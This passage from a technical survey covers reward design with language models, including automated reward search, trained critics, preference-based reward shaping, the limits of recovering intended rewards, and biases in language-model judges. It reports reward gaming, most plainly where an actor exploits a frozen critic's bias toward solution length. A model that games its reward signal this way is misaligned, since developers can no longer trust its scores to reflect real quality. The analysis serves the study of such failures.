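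*Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) added a planning stage in a system called RE-GoT. GPT-4o first draws up a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are the robot's actions between them. It then writes reward code for the difficult stages, along with the conditions that count as success. Gemini 1.5 Pro reviews recordings of the trained policy and suggests changes. Revisions are based on these comments, so here too the evaluation comes from a model.

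On ten household tasks from RoboGen, average success rose from 42.25% with RoboGen's own generated rewards to 74.5% with RE-GoT. Success at closing a dispenser lid rose from 25% to 90%, but success at loading a dishwasher stayed at 10% because the randomly placed furniture often kept the door from opening fully. On four ManiSkill2 tasks, RE-GoT averaged 93.73% success and beat both Text2Reward and self-alignment on every task. The revisions brought almost no improvement without the graph on the two tasks for which Yao and colleagues show that comparison.

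On the drawer task, success declined after a million training steps, and Yao and colleagues suspect that Gemini misread the recordings. If so, the part of the system that was supposed to detect problems produced the wrong comments, and the researchers saw the decline only because they measured success separately.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

In Eureka, the language model chooses both the terms of the reward and their weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, found that it often chose the weights badly. By their count, Eureka's results got worse during the search on 23% of Isaac tasks. In three-quarters of those cases the model had changed only the weights, and on one task it kept returning to the same few settings.

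The URDP system separates choosing reward terms from choosing their weights. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, proposes sets of reward terms. URDP gives each term an uncertainty score of 1 minus the share of proposals that contain a nearly identical term. A term that appears in 12 of 16 proposals scores 0.25, and one that appears once scores about 0.94. URDP drops duplicate proposals before any training and tries more weights for the more uncertain ones. It chooses the weights for each remaining proposal by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to pick the next weights to test.

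Testing each set of weights requires training a policy, so URDP in effect has three levels: the policy, the weights and the terms. URDP makes its final selection using the environment's own measure, either a success rate or the benchmark's fitness function.

| Benchmark | URDP | Eureka | Text2Reward | Expert reward | Training runs, URDP / Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, 9 tasks (expert = 1) | 3.42 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 39.5 / 68.7 |
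| Two-handed, 20 tasks (success) | 67.5% | 46.6% | 45.2% | 45.9% | 57.8 / 80.1 |
| ManiSkill2, 6 tasks (success) | 79.2% | 44.9% | 55.4% | 43.4% | 32.3 / 98.7 |

Language models are better at identifying what matters in a task than at deciding how much each thing should count. When Yang and colleagues had the language model choose the weights and kept the rest of the system unchanged, results got worse. Self-alignment and ProgressCounts led to similar findings by other methods. Yang and colleagues claim a 132% gain over Eureka on Isaac, but the scores in their table give 113%.

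The uncertainty score also identified unusual ideas. Terms that scored above 0.9 were often ones that human designers had not used, and removing them lowered final performance on a task with a simulated hand. Agreement between a model's answers therefore indicates that an idea is familiar to the model, but not necessarily that it is the most useful.

### LEARN-Opt: the model writes the metric

LEARN-Opt requires the least human input. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, gave it a written description of the system and a one-sentence goal, such as "Open the cabinet door", without source code or a fitness function. The language model, GPT-4.1 nano in the main tests, writes eight reward programs per round. It also builds three analysers, each with a metric for judging the trained policies and a rule for ranking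 them. The program that gets the most votes from the analysers becomes the starting point for the next round.

The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks. They gave Eureka human-written metrics and used the same metrics to evaluate both systems. These results come from training runs with random seeds that neither search had used:

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best / average | LEARN-Opt, best / average | LEARN-Opt with human metric, average |
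|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher) | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps open (higher) | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CartPole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 6.88 |

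LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original reward on four of the five tasks, but its average reward was worse than the original on all five, as was Eureka's. A user therefore has to run the system many times and pick the best result. Cardenoso and Caarls used the human-written metrics to pick it, on the same runs that supplied the reported scores. A user without such a metric would have to rely on the analysers for this choice too, and the experiments don't test how well that works.

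The researchers also used human metrics to choose the number of analysers. They checked, on 150 sets of results, how often the analysers' vote matched the choice based on the human metric. Agreement increased with the number of analysers up to three, then levelled off. It fell when each analyser used more than one metric.

The last column of the table shows the effect of a human metric inside the loop. The average for the ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average distance fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The humanoid and cabinet results hardly changed, and CartPole got worse. The model's own metrics therefore seem to have limited performance on the ant and quadcopter tasks.

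### When the task reward fits two goals

Sometimes a task reward exists but doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy that matched the goal during training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) studies this in a maze game where a mouse earns a reward of 10 for reaching cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper-right region of the maze, so an agent could learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. In the test mazes the cheese could be anywhere.

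The researchers trained an agent normally for 50 million steps and then showed GPT-4 Turbo some of its episodes. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then ran the agent, without further training, in mazes with the cheese in random places. From 158 of these episodes they made 1,800 pairs and asked GPT-4 which episode in each pair was better. GPT-4 chose the second episode 56% of the time, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A network learned a reward from these preferences, and the agent trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes on

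```
λ · (learned reward)  +  (1 − λ) · (cheese reward)
```

For seven sizes of the training region, the agent with λ at 1 did better in the test mazes than an agent trained only on the cheese reward. For three sizes, the two did equally well. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the goal and the proxy led to the same behaviour in training, so the learned reward had nothing to penalise. With λ at 0.5 and regions smaller than size 4, the benefit disappeared because the cheese reward outweighed the occasional penalties. The comparison appears to use one agent per setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

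The researchers set λ by hand. They could not have chosen it with an upper level that measured training return, because their agents earned the maximum of 10 in training whether or not they generalised well.

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, could judge mazes better than it could solve them. It was shown 100 paths, half of which reached the cheese, and correctly identified whether they did in 77% of cases, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes. Checking can be easier than doing, which supports using language models as judges. But the model did not have to work out the goal, because the prompt stated that the mouse should get to the cheese.

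### Is a human-defined standard still necessary?

Several of these methods are meant to design rewards without human supervision. The table lists what guides each search and what the researchers used to check the result.

| Method | What steers the search | Source of that standard | Check on the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment | GPT-4's rankings and a success rate | Model and environment | Success rate |
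| Eureka | Fitness function F | Environment, as written by people | The same F; a user study for one task |
| Text2Reward with feedback | Comments on the trained policy | Person | Success rate, in later comparisons without the feedback |
| Reward from videos | Gemini's comparison with a video | Model, with a video that people chose | Expert-tuned score and ten raters |
| RE-GoT | Gemini's comments on recordings | Model | Success rate |
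| URDP | Success rate or fitness function | Environment | The same measures |
| LEARN-Opt | Vote of three analysers | Model | Human-written metrics |

Three of these searches can run on a model's judgement alone once a person has described the task. In every case, though, the evidence that the search worked comes from a measure outside the model. The methods spare people the repeated work of revising the reward, but they haven't shown that a designer can tell whether the reward is right without an independent measure.

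Self-alignment may not correct a reward function that omits an important feature, because the text GPT-4 ranks contains only the features that its own reward function computes. For example, if GPT-4 writes a reward for pushing a chair and forgets to include whether the chair tips over, the trajectory descriptions will also omit tipping, and GPT-4 can't rank a trajectory lower for it. GPT-4's ranking may then agree perfectly with the reward function's, leaving the Bayesian update nothing to correct. A success check might expose the mistake, but only if it requires the chair to stay upright.

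Voting doesn't solve this problem either, because analysers that come from the same model and read the same description can make the same mistakes. If three analysers each choose wrongly 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when their errors are identical. LEARN-Opt's agreement with human metrics stopped improving after three analysers, as one would expect if many of the remaining errors were shared.

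Using a different model as the judge should help, especially if it receives different information. In the video method and RE-GoT, GPT-4o writes the reward code while Gemini watches the robot, so Gemini could notice a fallen chair that the reward code doesn't account for. But both systems also give Gemini the reward function and its component values, which may draw its attention to the same features. Neither study measured how often the two models make the same mistake. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in the reward code and counting how many the judge reports with and without access to the code.

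## How is the scheme used to train language models themselves?

When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. In mathematics and programming, the primary reward is usually a check of the finished answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The auxiliary signal comes from another model, either as a score, like the process rewards discussed earlier, or as a written critique. Open-ended requests often have no correct answer to check against, so developers rely on people's preferences or on a model of those preferences.

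Rewarding a language model only when its answer passes a check gives a sparse reward, like rewarding an agent only when it reaches the goal cell in a grid. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 200 short programming tasks, with four answers per task, and found that 74% of the groups gave no learning signal.

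### Bi-NAC: training the critic on whether its feedback helps

Their method, Bi-NAC, uses two language models. The actor reads a problem x and writes an attempt y₀. The critic reads both and writes feedback z, and the actor then writes a revised answer y₁, which earns the reward R. With θ for the actor's parameters and φ for the critic's, the problem is

```
J(φ, θ)  =  E[ R(x, y₁) ]

upper level:   choose φ to maximise  J( φ, θ*(φ) )
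lower level:   θ*(φ) = the θ that maximises  J( φ, θ )
```

Both levels maximise the same quantity. The critique changes the actor's input but not its reward, so a bad critic can make the actor perform worse but can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. In BiPaRS and BARFI, by contrast, a bad hint could give the wrong behaviour a higher reward than the right one.

The shared objective also simplifies the hypergradient:

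```
dJ/dφ  =  ∂J/∂φ  +  ∂J/∂θ · dθ*/dφ
```

At θ* the actor can't improve J any further, so ∂J/∂θ is 0 and the compute-heavy term drops out. An ordinary policy-gradient update of the critic would then be enough.

During training, though, the actor hasn't converged. Singh and colleagues therefore add λ · [J(φ, θ) − J(φ, θ*(φ))] to the objective, a penalty on how far the actor falls short of the best one for this critic. The critic's update becomes

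```
(1 + λ) · E_current[ R · ∇_φ log π_φ(z | x, y₀) ]  −  λ · E_best[ R · ∇_φ log π_φ(z | x, y₀) ]
```

where the two averages use answers from the current actor and from the best actor. This needs only first derivatives. Nobody has the best actor, however, so the algorithm substitutes a recent checkpoint of the actor.

That substitution probably changes what the update does. Suppose λ is 1, and a piece of feedback leads the current actor to a correct answer 60% of the time and the checkpoint 40% of the time. The feedback's average weight in the update is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.8. Feedback that works 60% of the time for both gets 0.6. The critic therefore learns to favour feedback that the actor has recently become better at using. This may well help, but the derivation assumes a reference actor at least as good as the current one, and an older checkpoint is usually worse.

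### How much does the trained critic add?

The most informative results are for the 1B Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Setup | Feedback | Actor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | Untrained | 26.2% |
| GRPO alone | None | Trained | 36.6% |
| Untrained pair | Untrained critic | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Critic training only | Trained critic | Untrained | 38.0% |
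| SCoRe | One fixed instruction | Trained | 39.6% |
| Bi-NAC without the penalty | Trained critic | Trained | 41.8% |
| Bi-NAC | Trained critic | Trained | 46.6% |

Without any training, a critique and a second attempt raise accuracy by about nine points, almost as much as GRPO does. Bi-NAC's ten-point lead over GRPO therefore includes the benefit of answering twice. Its seven-point lead over SCoRe, which uses fixed feedback, is a better measure of the trained critic's contribution, but SCoRe's feedback is weak. It gives the actor the same general instruction every time, to look for a possible error and rewrite the solution. Singh and colleagues report that methods with critiques from a separate, untrained model gained about as little as SCoRe.

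The penalty accounts for 4.8 of the seven points. With 500 problems, the chance error on a difference between two such scores is about three points if the errors are independent, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence for the two-level term.

The comparison with larger models also covers MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method and total size | MATH-500 | MBPP | GPQA |
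|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-NAC, 2B | 46.6% | 66.7% | 41.2% |
| GRPO, 3B | 41.4% | 61.6% | 36.4% |
| Bi-NAC, 6B | 51.4% | 75.0% | 49.3% |
| GRPO, 7B | 48.4% | 72.2% | 43.6% |

At 8B, Bi-NAC scored 56.3% on GPQA, and SCoRe scored 44.6%. The extra parameters of a second model don't seem to explain the gains, since a single 1B model in both roles reached 46.8% on MATH-500. But the 7B baseline probably comes from the Qwen family and the 6B system from Llama, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The claimed saving in training time is also uncertain, because the paper reports the same 18.5 hours for GRPO with a 1B model as with a 3B model.

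On the harder AIME 2024 competition, feedback from Bi-NAC raised the accuracy of a 1.7B Qwen model from 6.7% to 13.3%, a gain of two correct answers out of 30.

Bi-NAC's upper level does have an independent standard, because neither the actor nor the critic can change how answers are checked. Test cases check the programs, and another language model, o3-mini, judges whether each mathematical answer is algebraically equivalent to the reference.

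The standard applies to the revised answer, though, not to the accuracy of the critique. In one of the paper's examples, the actor had to write a function that keeps only the strings with a given prefix, and its first attempt contained no code to filter the list. The critic didn't mention this and instead asked for checks on unusual inputs, including a wrong rule that an empty prefix should return an empty list. The actor ignored that rule and wrote a correct function, so the critique would earn the full reward. A developer who wanted trustworthy critiques would need to check them separately.

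### Designing a reward around the base model's bias

For open-ended requests, developers often use a reward model trained on people's preferences. They also penalise the language model for moving away from the base model it started as. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it helps to keep the text fluent. The best policy under the reward and the penalty together has a known form:

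```
aligned(y | x)  ∝  base(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

The base model's probabilities remain a factor in the aligned model's probabilities, so the base model's biases carry over. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these responses at 1 and 2, respectively. With β at 1, using those values as the rewards raises the probability of the neutral response to only 23%. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises it to 69%, which increases the user's expected value from 1.23 to 1.69.

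They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will respond. The leader chooses a reward between 0 and a bound B to maximise U, the average value to the user of the resulting answers. The language model follows according to the formula above. Because the response is known exactly, so is the hypergradient:

```
dU/dr(y)  =  (1/β) · p(y) · [ value(y) − U ]
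```

Here p(y) is the aligned model's probability of response y. Raising a response's reward helps if the response is better than the current average and hurts if it is worse. The optimal reward is therefore B for every response above a threshold, equal to the average value the aligned model achieves, and 0 for every response below it. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, so rewards of 0 and 3 are optimal.

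The threshold changes with the bound, B. Suppose three responses have base probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and are worth 1, 2 and 3. When B is 2, the best design boosts the responses worth 2 and 3, and the average value is 1.81. When B is 6, boosting both would raise the average to 2.24, so the response worth 2 would be below average. The best design then boosts only the response worth 3, which raises the average to 2.92.

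In practice, Wang and colleagues sample ten answers from the base model, score them, and solve for the threshold numerically. They replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth S-shaped curve, because a tiny difference in score near the threshold could otherwise change the reward from 0 to B.

The theory assumes that the reward model captures what the user wants and that the language model responds exactly as the formula predicts. The reward is bounded because the reward model is imperfect, and Wang and colleagues prove that the bound limits how far the aligned model can move from the base model. They also tested the effect of the bound using ARGS, a method that scores candidate tokens with the reward model during generation. When they strengthened an unbounded reward, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the answers as good as the base model's or better less than 40% of the time. A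 tight cap on the reward prevented this.

The experiments did not train any language models. They used the shaped reward only to steer generation by Qwen3-8B and an 8B Llama 3 model, and the paper leaves training to future work. The method got the highest average reward in all six comparisons, by modest margins. For Qwen on one set of prompts, the average was 2.76 with no steering, 3.23 with ordinary ARGS and 3.33 with the shaped reward. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as equal to or better than those produced with unshaped rewards about 67% of the time. Because this figure includes ties, two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

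The upper-level standard does not depend on the language model, because the reward model stays fixed. But in the main results, the same reward model both guided and scored the answers. When different reward models scored the answers, the gain over ordinary ARGS was 0.20 with a related model and 0.06 with one whose rankings differed from the guiding model's on 40% of pairs. The method is designed to amplify the reward model's judgements, so an answer it wrongly scores well above the threshold gets nearly the full bonus.

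### Likelihood as the upper-level objective

The standard for judging a reward can also be a set of good examples. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) choose a reward so that the model trained on it assigns high probability, or likelihood, to real data. The lower level trains the model by policy gradient on a reward that compares each generated output ŷ with the real output y, plus λ times the entropy. Developers usually maximise likelihood directly, which is how language models learn to predict the next token. The argument for using reinforcement learning instead is that it seems to erase less of a model's earlier knowledge.

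The one-dimensional case shows what the upper level learns. Let the real outputs have noise with variance σ², and let the reward be −u·(ŷ − y)²:

```
model variance after lower-level training:   λ / (2u)
model variance with the highest likelihood:  σ²
best reward parameter:                       u = λ / (2σ²)
```

With λ at 1 and a noise variance of 4, the best u is 1/8. If u were 1, the model would have a variance of 0.5 and be far too certain. The penalty for missing any single example should therefore be smaller when the data are noisier. On synthetic data, a solver that uses the same implicit differentiation as BARFI found a value close to this optimum.

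Results on real data were mixed. Benechehab and colleagues got higher accuracy than direct likelihood training on two classification tasks (82.0% against 79.8% on one, and 52.4% against 48.6% on the other), but they set the reward with the formula and an estimated variance instead of solving the two-level problem. When they did solve it for the task of predicting a simulated robot's movements, squared error was between a third and a half of that under direct training. Direct training achieved much better likelihood, even though likelihood was the upper-level objective.

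The researchers did not test the scheme on language models and list fine-tuning them as future work. The data provides an independent standard because training cannot change it, but the model can learn any errors in the data. The reward also needs a real output for comparison, so it can't score answers to prompts outside the dataset.

### SAIL: from two levels to one

Training on preferences often runs in a loop. The reward model learns from comparisons of responses, the policy learns from the reward model, and the updated policy generates the next responses to compare. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a two-level problem. The upper level chooses the reward that best predicts preferences between the policy's responses, and the lower level finds the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty. Solving this directly normally requires second derivatives,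 which are impractical for models with billions of parameters. PARL, an earlier method for small policies, approximates these derivatives, and Zeng and colleagues avoid them with a penalty term.

SAIL instead removes the lower level by turning the formula for the aligned model around:

```
r(x, y)  =  β · log( policy(y | x) / base(y | x) )  +  a term that depends only on x
```

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy's probabilities then determine the predicted preference. For example, with β at 1, if training doubles the probability of one response and halves that of the other, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) already used this substitution on fixed datasets. SAIL adds a gradient term to account for how changing the policy changes the responses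 it generates.

Ding and colleagues tried three versions, each of which mixed new material with an existing set of preferences. These results are from 2024, with a 0.5B Qwen model:

| Version | New responses from | New labels from | Gain in win rate over DPO | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | Policy | 3.9 points | 12% |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | 11.6 points | 86% |
| DPR | Policy | Separate reward model | 11.4 points | 189% |

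GPT-4 compared answers from trained 8B Llama 3 models with the dataset's chosen answers. It preferred the trained model's answer 39.1% of the time for DPO, 36.4% for DDP, 50.4% for DPP and 47.2% for DPR.

In DPR, the separate reward model is a standard that doesn't change with the policy. DDP and DPP have no such standard for their new labels, and the mathematics shows why this is a problem. Suppose the policy supplies all the labels and predicts that response A beats B with probability p. The average objective for this pair is

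```
p · log p  +  (1 − p) · log(1 − p)
```

This value is −0.50 at p = 0.8 and −0.06 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. The policy therefore scores higher on its own labels when it is more certain, whichever response is better. Only the original preferences provide outside information about which response is better. This may be why DPP became unstable when more than 30% of the material was new.

*Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) tests a fixed judge. It starts with an ordinary PPO run on mathematics problems with checked answers. It then freezes the run's critic, a network that predicts how well a partial solution will turn out, and continues training the actor with the critic's calibrated prediction as the only reward. With the continuous score as the reward, the actor first did better than PPO with checked answers, then lost the gain. The critic's score depended partly on solution length,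 and the actor exploited this. Correcting for length and reducing the score to a yes/no reward prevented this exploit. Freezing the critic stops its standard from changing as the actor trains, but it also leaves the critic's mistakes uncorrected, so the actor can learn to exploit them.

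## When can the intended reward be recovered?

A judge's answers may fit a wrong reward as well as they fit the intended one. How much this matters depends on whether the designer needs to recover the intended reward function itself, its ordering of policies from best to worst, or just one policy that does well under it. The function determines the ordering, and the ordering determines the best policy, but different functions can give the same ordering, and different orderings can have the same best policy.

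### The function, the ordering and one good policy

Suppose three policies have these expected returns:

| Policy | Intended reward | Doubled reward | Scrambled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Y | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The doubled reward puts the policies in the same order as the intended reward, while the scrambled reward preserves only the best policy. An agent that finds the best policy does equally well with either. An agent that reaches only the second-best policy under its training reward earns an intended return of 9 if it trained on the doubled reward and 0 if it trained on the scrambled one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ordering, since real learners often miss the best policy.

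*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* covered one harmless change to a reward, potential-based shaping. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a complete list of such changes for a given environment. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifting reward between possible next states without changing the average. For example, if a robot's step lands on dry or wet floor with equal probability, a reward of 5 for either floor has the same average as 10 for dry and 0 for wet.

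An upper level that measures primary return optimises only for one good policy. In the two-action problem, it made the wrong action's shaped reward negative, although that action's primary reward is 0. In the grid, BARFI learned a penalty for the centre, although the designer does not object to the agent passing through it. These learned rewards help a particular learner reach a good policy and should not be read as estimates of what the designer wants.

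Skalse and colleagues give a general test for methods that try to learn the intended reward. Even with unlimited data, a learner could end up with any reward function that would produce the same data as the intended one. This is harmless if all these reward functions lead to the same result in the application, such as the same best policy.

### Three outcomes and a gamble

Suppose a judge ranks outcome A above B and B above C. A robot might deliver a cup quickly (A), deliver it slowly (B) or drop it (C). Both of these rewards fit the ranking:

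```
                     A      B      C
cautious reward      1     0.9     0
bold reward          1     0.1     0
```

Now suppose hurrying leads to A half the time and to C the other half. Hurrying is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Going slowly is worth 0.9 under the cautious reward and 0.1 under the bold one, so the two rewards have opposite optimal policies. If the judge always gives the same ranking, asking it again won't show which reward was intended.

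If the robot could choose A directly, it would do so under either reward. The ambiguity matters because the outcome of hurrying is uncertain. Skalse and colleagues find that most types of data they study contain enough information to compute a best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show only the order of the outcomes.

One solution is to ask the judge about gambles. If the judge prefers B to an even chance of A or C, then B is worth more than 0.5 on this scale, and changing the odds narrows the range further. Skalse and colleagues show that a full set of preferences between gambles over trajectories fixes the reward well enough to order all policies. In Motif and self-alignment, the language model judges only single observations or trajectories, so its answers do not provide this information.

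### What choice probabilities add

The Bradley–Terry model offers another solution, because it assumes that a judge makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value. The designer can therefore work back from the proportion p of queries in which the judge prefers A to B:

```
r(A) − r(B)  =  log( p / (1 − p) )
```

The two rewards for the cup then predict different choices:

| Comparison | Cautious reward | Bold reward |
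|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 52% | 71% |
| B preferred to C | 71% | 52% |
| A preferred to C | 73% | 73% |

If the judge prefers B to C 71% of the time over many queries, the cautious reward fits and the bold one doesn't. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, a judge with this kind of noise reveals more about the reward than one who never errs. The result depends on the exact form of the noise and on having enough queries to measure each probability.

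Some things remain undetermined even when the model is right:

- **A constant.** As with Motif's message rewards, adding the same number to every score changes no prediction.
- **Gaps between unconnected groups.** According to *ResponseRank* (2025), even recovery up to a constant needs a strongly connected set of comparisons. If a judge compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs, nothing fixes the value of a poem relative to a program.
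- **The scale, if nobody knows how noisy the judge is.** Doubling every reward difference and halving the judge's reliability leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scale doesn't affect the ordering of policies, but it does matter when the designer adds the learned reward to a primary reward or a KL penalty.

Letting the noise vary between responses makes the ambiguity worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a related model in which each response has an average value and a spread. It proves that comparisons alone cannot determine either one. Both can be determined if we also know the probability that each response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds.

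Choice probabilities also may not measure importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contrasts correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Judges would prefer the better answer almost every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry gives the two improvements equal value. The paper adds that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to measure a probability directly. A reward network can pool evidence from similar pairs, but its estimate then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

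### When no reward fits the choices

Sometimes no set of scores matches the judge's choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest on average to the observed probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons the designer collected.

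The closest fit can even reverse the right order. Suppose A is best and C is worst, and the judge prefers A to B 52% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The better outcome wins every comparison. When all pairs appear equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks outcomes by their total share of wins:

```
A:   0.52 + 0.55  =  1.07
B:   0.48 + 0.70  =  1.18
C:   0.45 + 0.30  =  0.75
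```

B therefore gets the highest reward, although the judge prefers A to both alternatives. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that such reversals can happen when a judge notices some differences more easily than others. A split close to 50–50 may mean that two outcomes are about equally good, or that the important difference is hard to see. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small difference in reward in both cases.

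Xing's theory is about human judges. Xing found that no single set of scores can represent a pattern in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models. It seems reasonable to expect the same problem with language-model judges. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, the judge in self-alignment, often misranked trajectories with subtle numerical differences. A difference of a centimetre may look unimportant in a text description but determine whether a peg is in the hole.

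### Random errors and consistent ones

Self-alignment assumes that GPT-4 ranks trajectories as the intended reward would, apart from random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The misrankings fit this assumption if GPT-4 errs in both directions on close pairs, but contradict it if the errors are mostly in one direction.

A short calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose trajectory A is better than B by 0.5, so an unbiased judge prefers A 62% of the time. Another judge has the same random noise but adds 1 to its score for the trajectory with the longer description, which is B. For this judge the difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it prefers A only 38% of the time. The table shows the estimated difference, with its standard error, after different numbers of independent queries.

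| Queries | Unbiased judge | Judge biased towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 ± 0.21 | −0.5 ± 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 ± 0.07 | −0.5 ± 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 ± 0.02 | −0.5 ± 0.02 |

More queries make the unbiased judge's estimate more accurate. They also make the designer more confident in the biased judge's wrong answer.

The problem may not show up as a poor fit. If every description gets a fixed bonus for its length, Bradley–Terry fits the choices perfectly with a reward equal to the intended reward plus the bonus. Xing proves this for a general class of biases and shows that comparison data alone are not enough to separate the intended reward from the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about human raters. Neural networks often tolerate much random label noise, but a reward model is likely to learn a consistent shift in the labels.

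Some biases are easy to remove. The designer can cancel out a preference for whichever option comes second by asking about each pair in both orders, as Nait El Barj and Sautory did with their maze episodes. This doesn't remove a preference for long descriptions, because each description stays the same length when the order changes.

Recent tests of language-model judges found both kinds of error. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, held fixed a set of answers to questions about videos and changed only the ratio of "yes" to "no" verdicts among the judge's worked examples. Within the range they tested, the resulting bias could raise scores but not lower them. Scores also varied by up to 18 points depending on which examples they drew. Averaging over several draws reduces that variation, but removing the bias requires a balanced set of examples.

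In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again with ordinary random sampling. Repeated queries can average out this error. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found consistent biases towards certain formatting styles, and a length bias that differed between model families. A correction that works for one provider's model may therefore fail for another's.

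Correcting for length also requires knowing whether length is relevant to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that, on a set of news summaries where people scored longer ones higher, removing the effect of length lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. The correction helped only when the trusted standard did not share the judge's preference. The paper describes some frontier models as unbiased, but the samples were small and the claim covers only the models and prompt tested.

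Trusted labels can supply the missing information, but using a weak judge doesn't greatly reduce the number needed. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier result that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, debiasing can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

### What varied environments add

A reward can also be ambiguous because an agent's behaviour mixes what pays now with what pays later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study this when the data are an expert's actions instead of a judge's comparisons. The expert maximises reward plus λ times entropy, and the observer knows its policy π exactly. They prove that the policy fits every reward of the form

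```
f(s, a)  =  λ·log π(a | s)  +  v(s)  −  γ·E[ v(next state) ]
```

where v can be any function of the state. In the five-by-five grid with four moves per cell, the reward consists of 100 numbers. Because the probabilities in each cell add up to 1, the policy supplies only three independent numbers per cell, or 75 in total. The other 25 remain free.

Observing how an expert with the same preferences chooses in a different situation can identify the reward. Suppose λ is 1 and an expert picks the left of two doors 7.4 times as often as the right. The left door may give an extra reward of 2 immediately, or an extra reward of 2.22 one step later, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 2. If the discount factor were 0.45, the immediate reward would still give odds of 7.4 to 1, but the delayed reward would be worth only 1 and give odds of 2.7 to 1.

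Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant if the discount factors or the environments differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of potential-based shaping. The reward cannot be identified if shaping it with a suitable potential in each environment can produce the same new reward in both.

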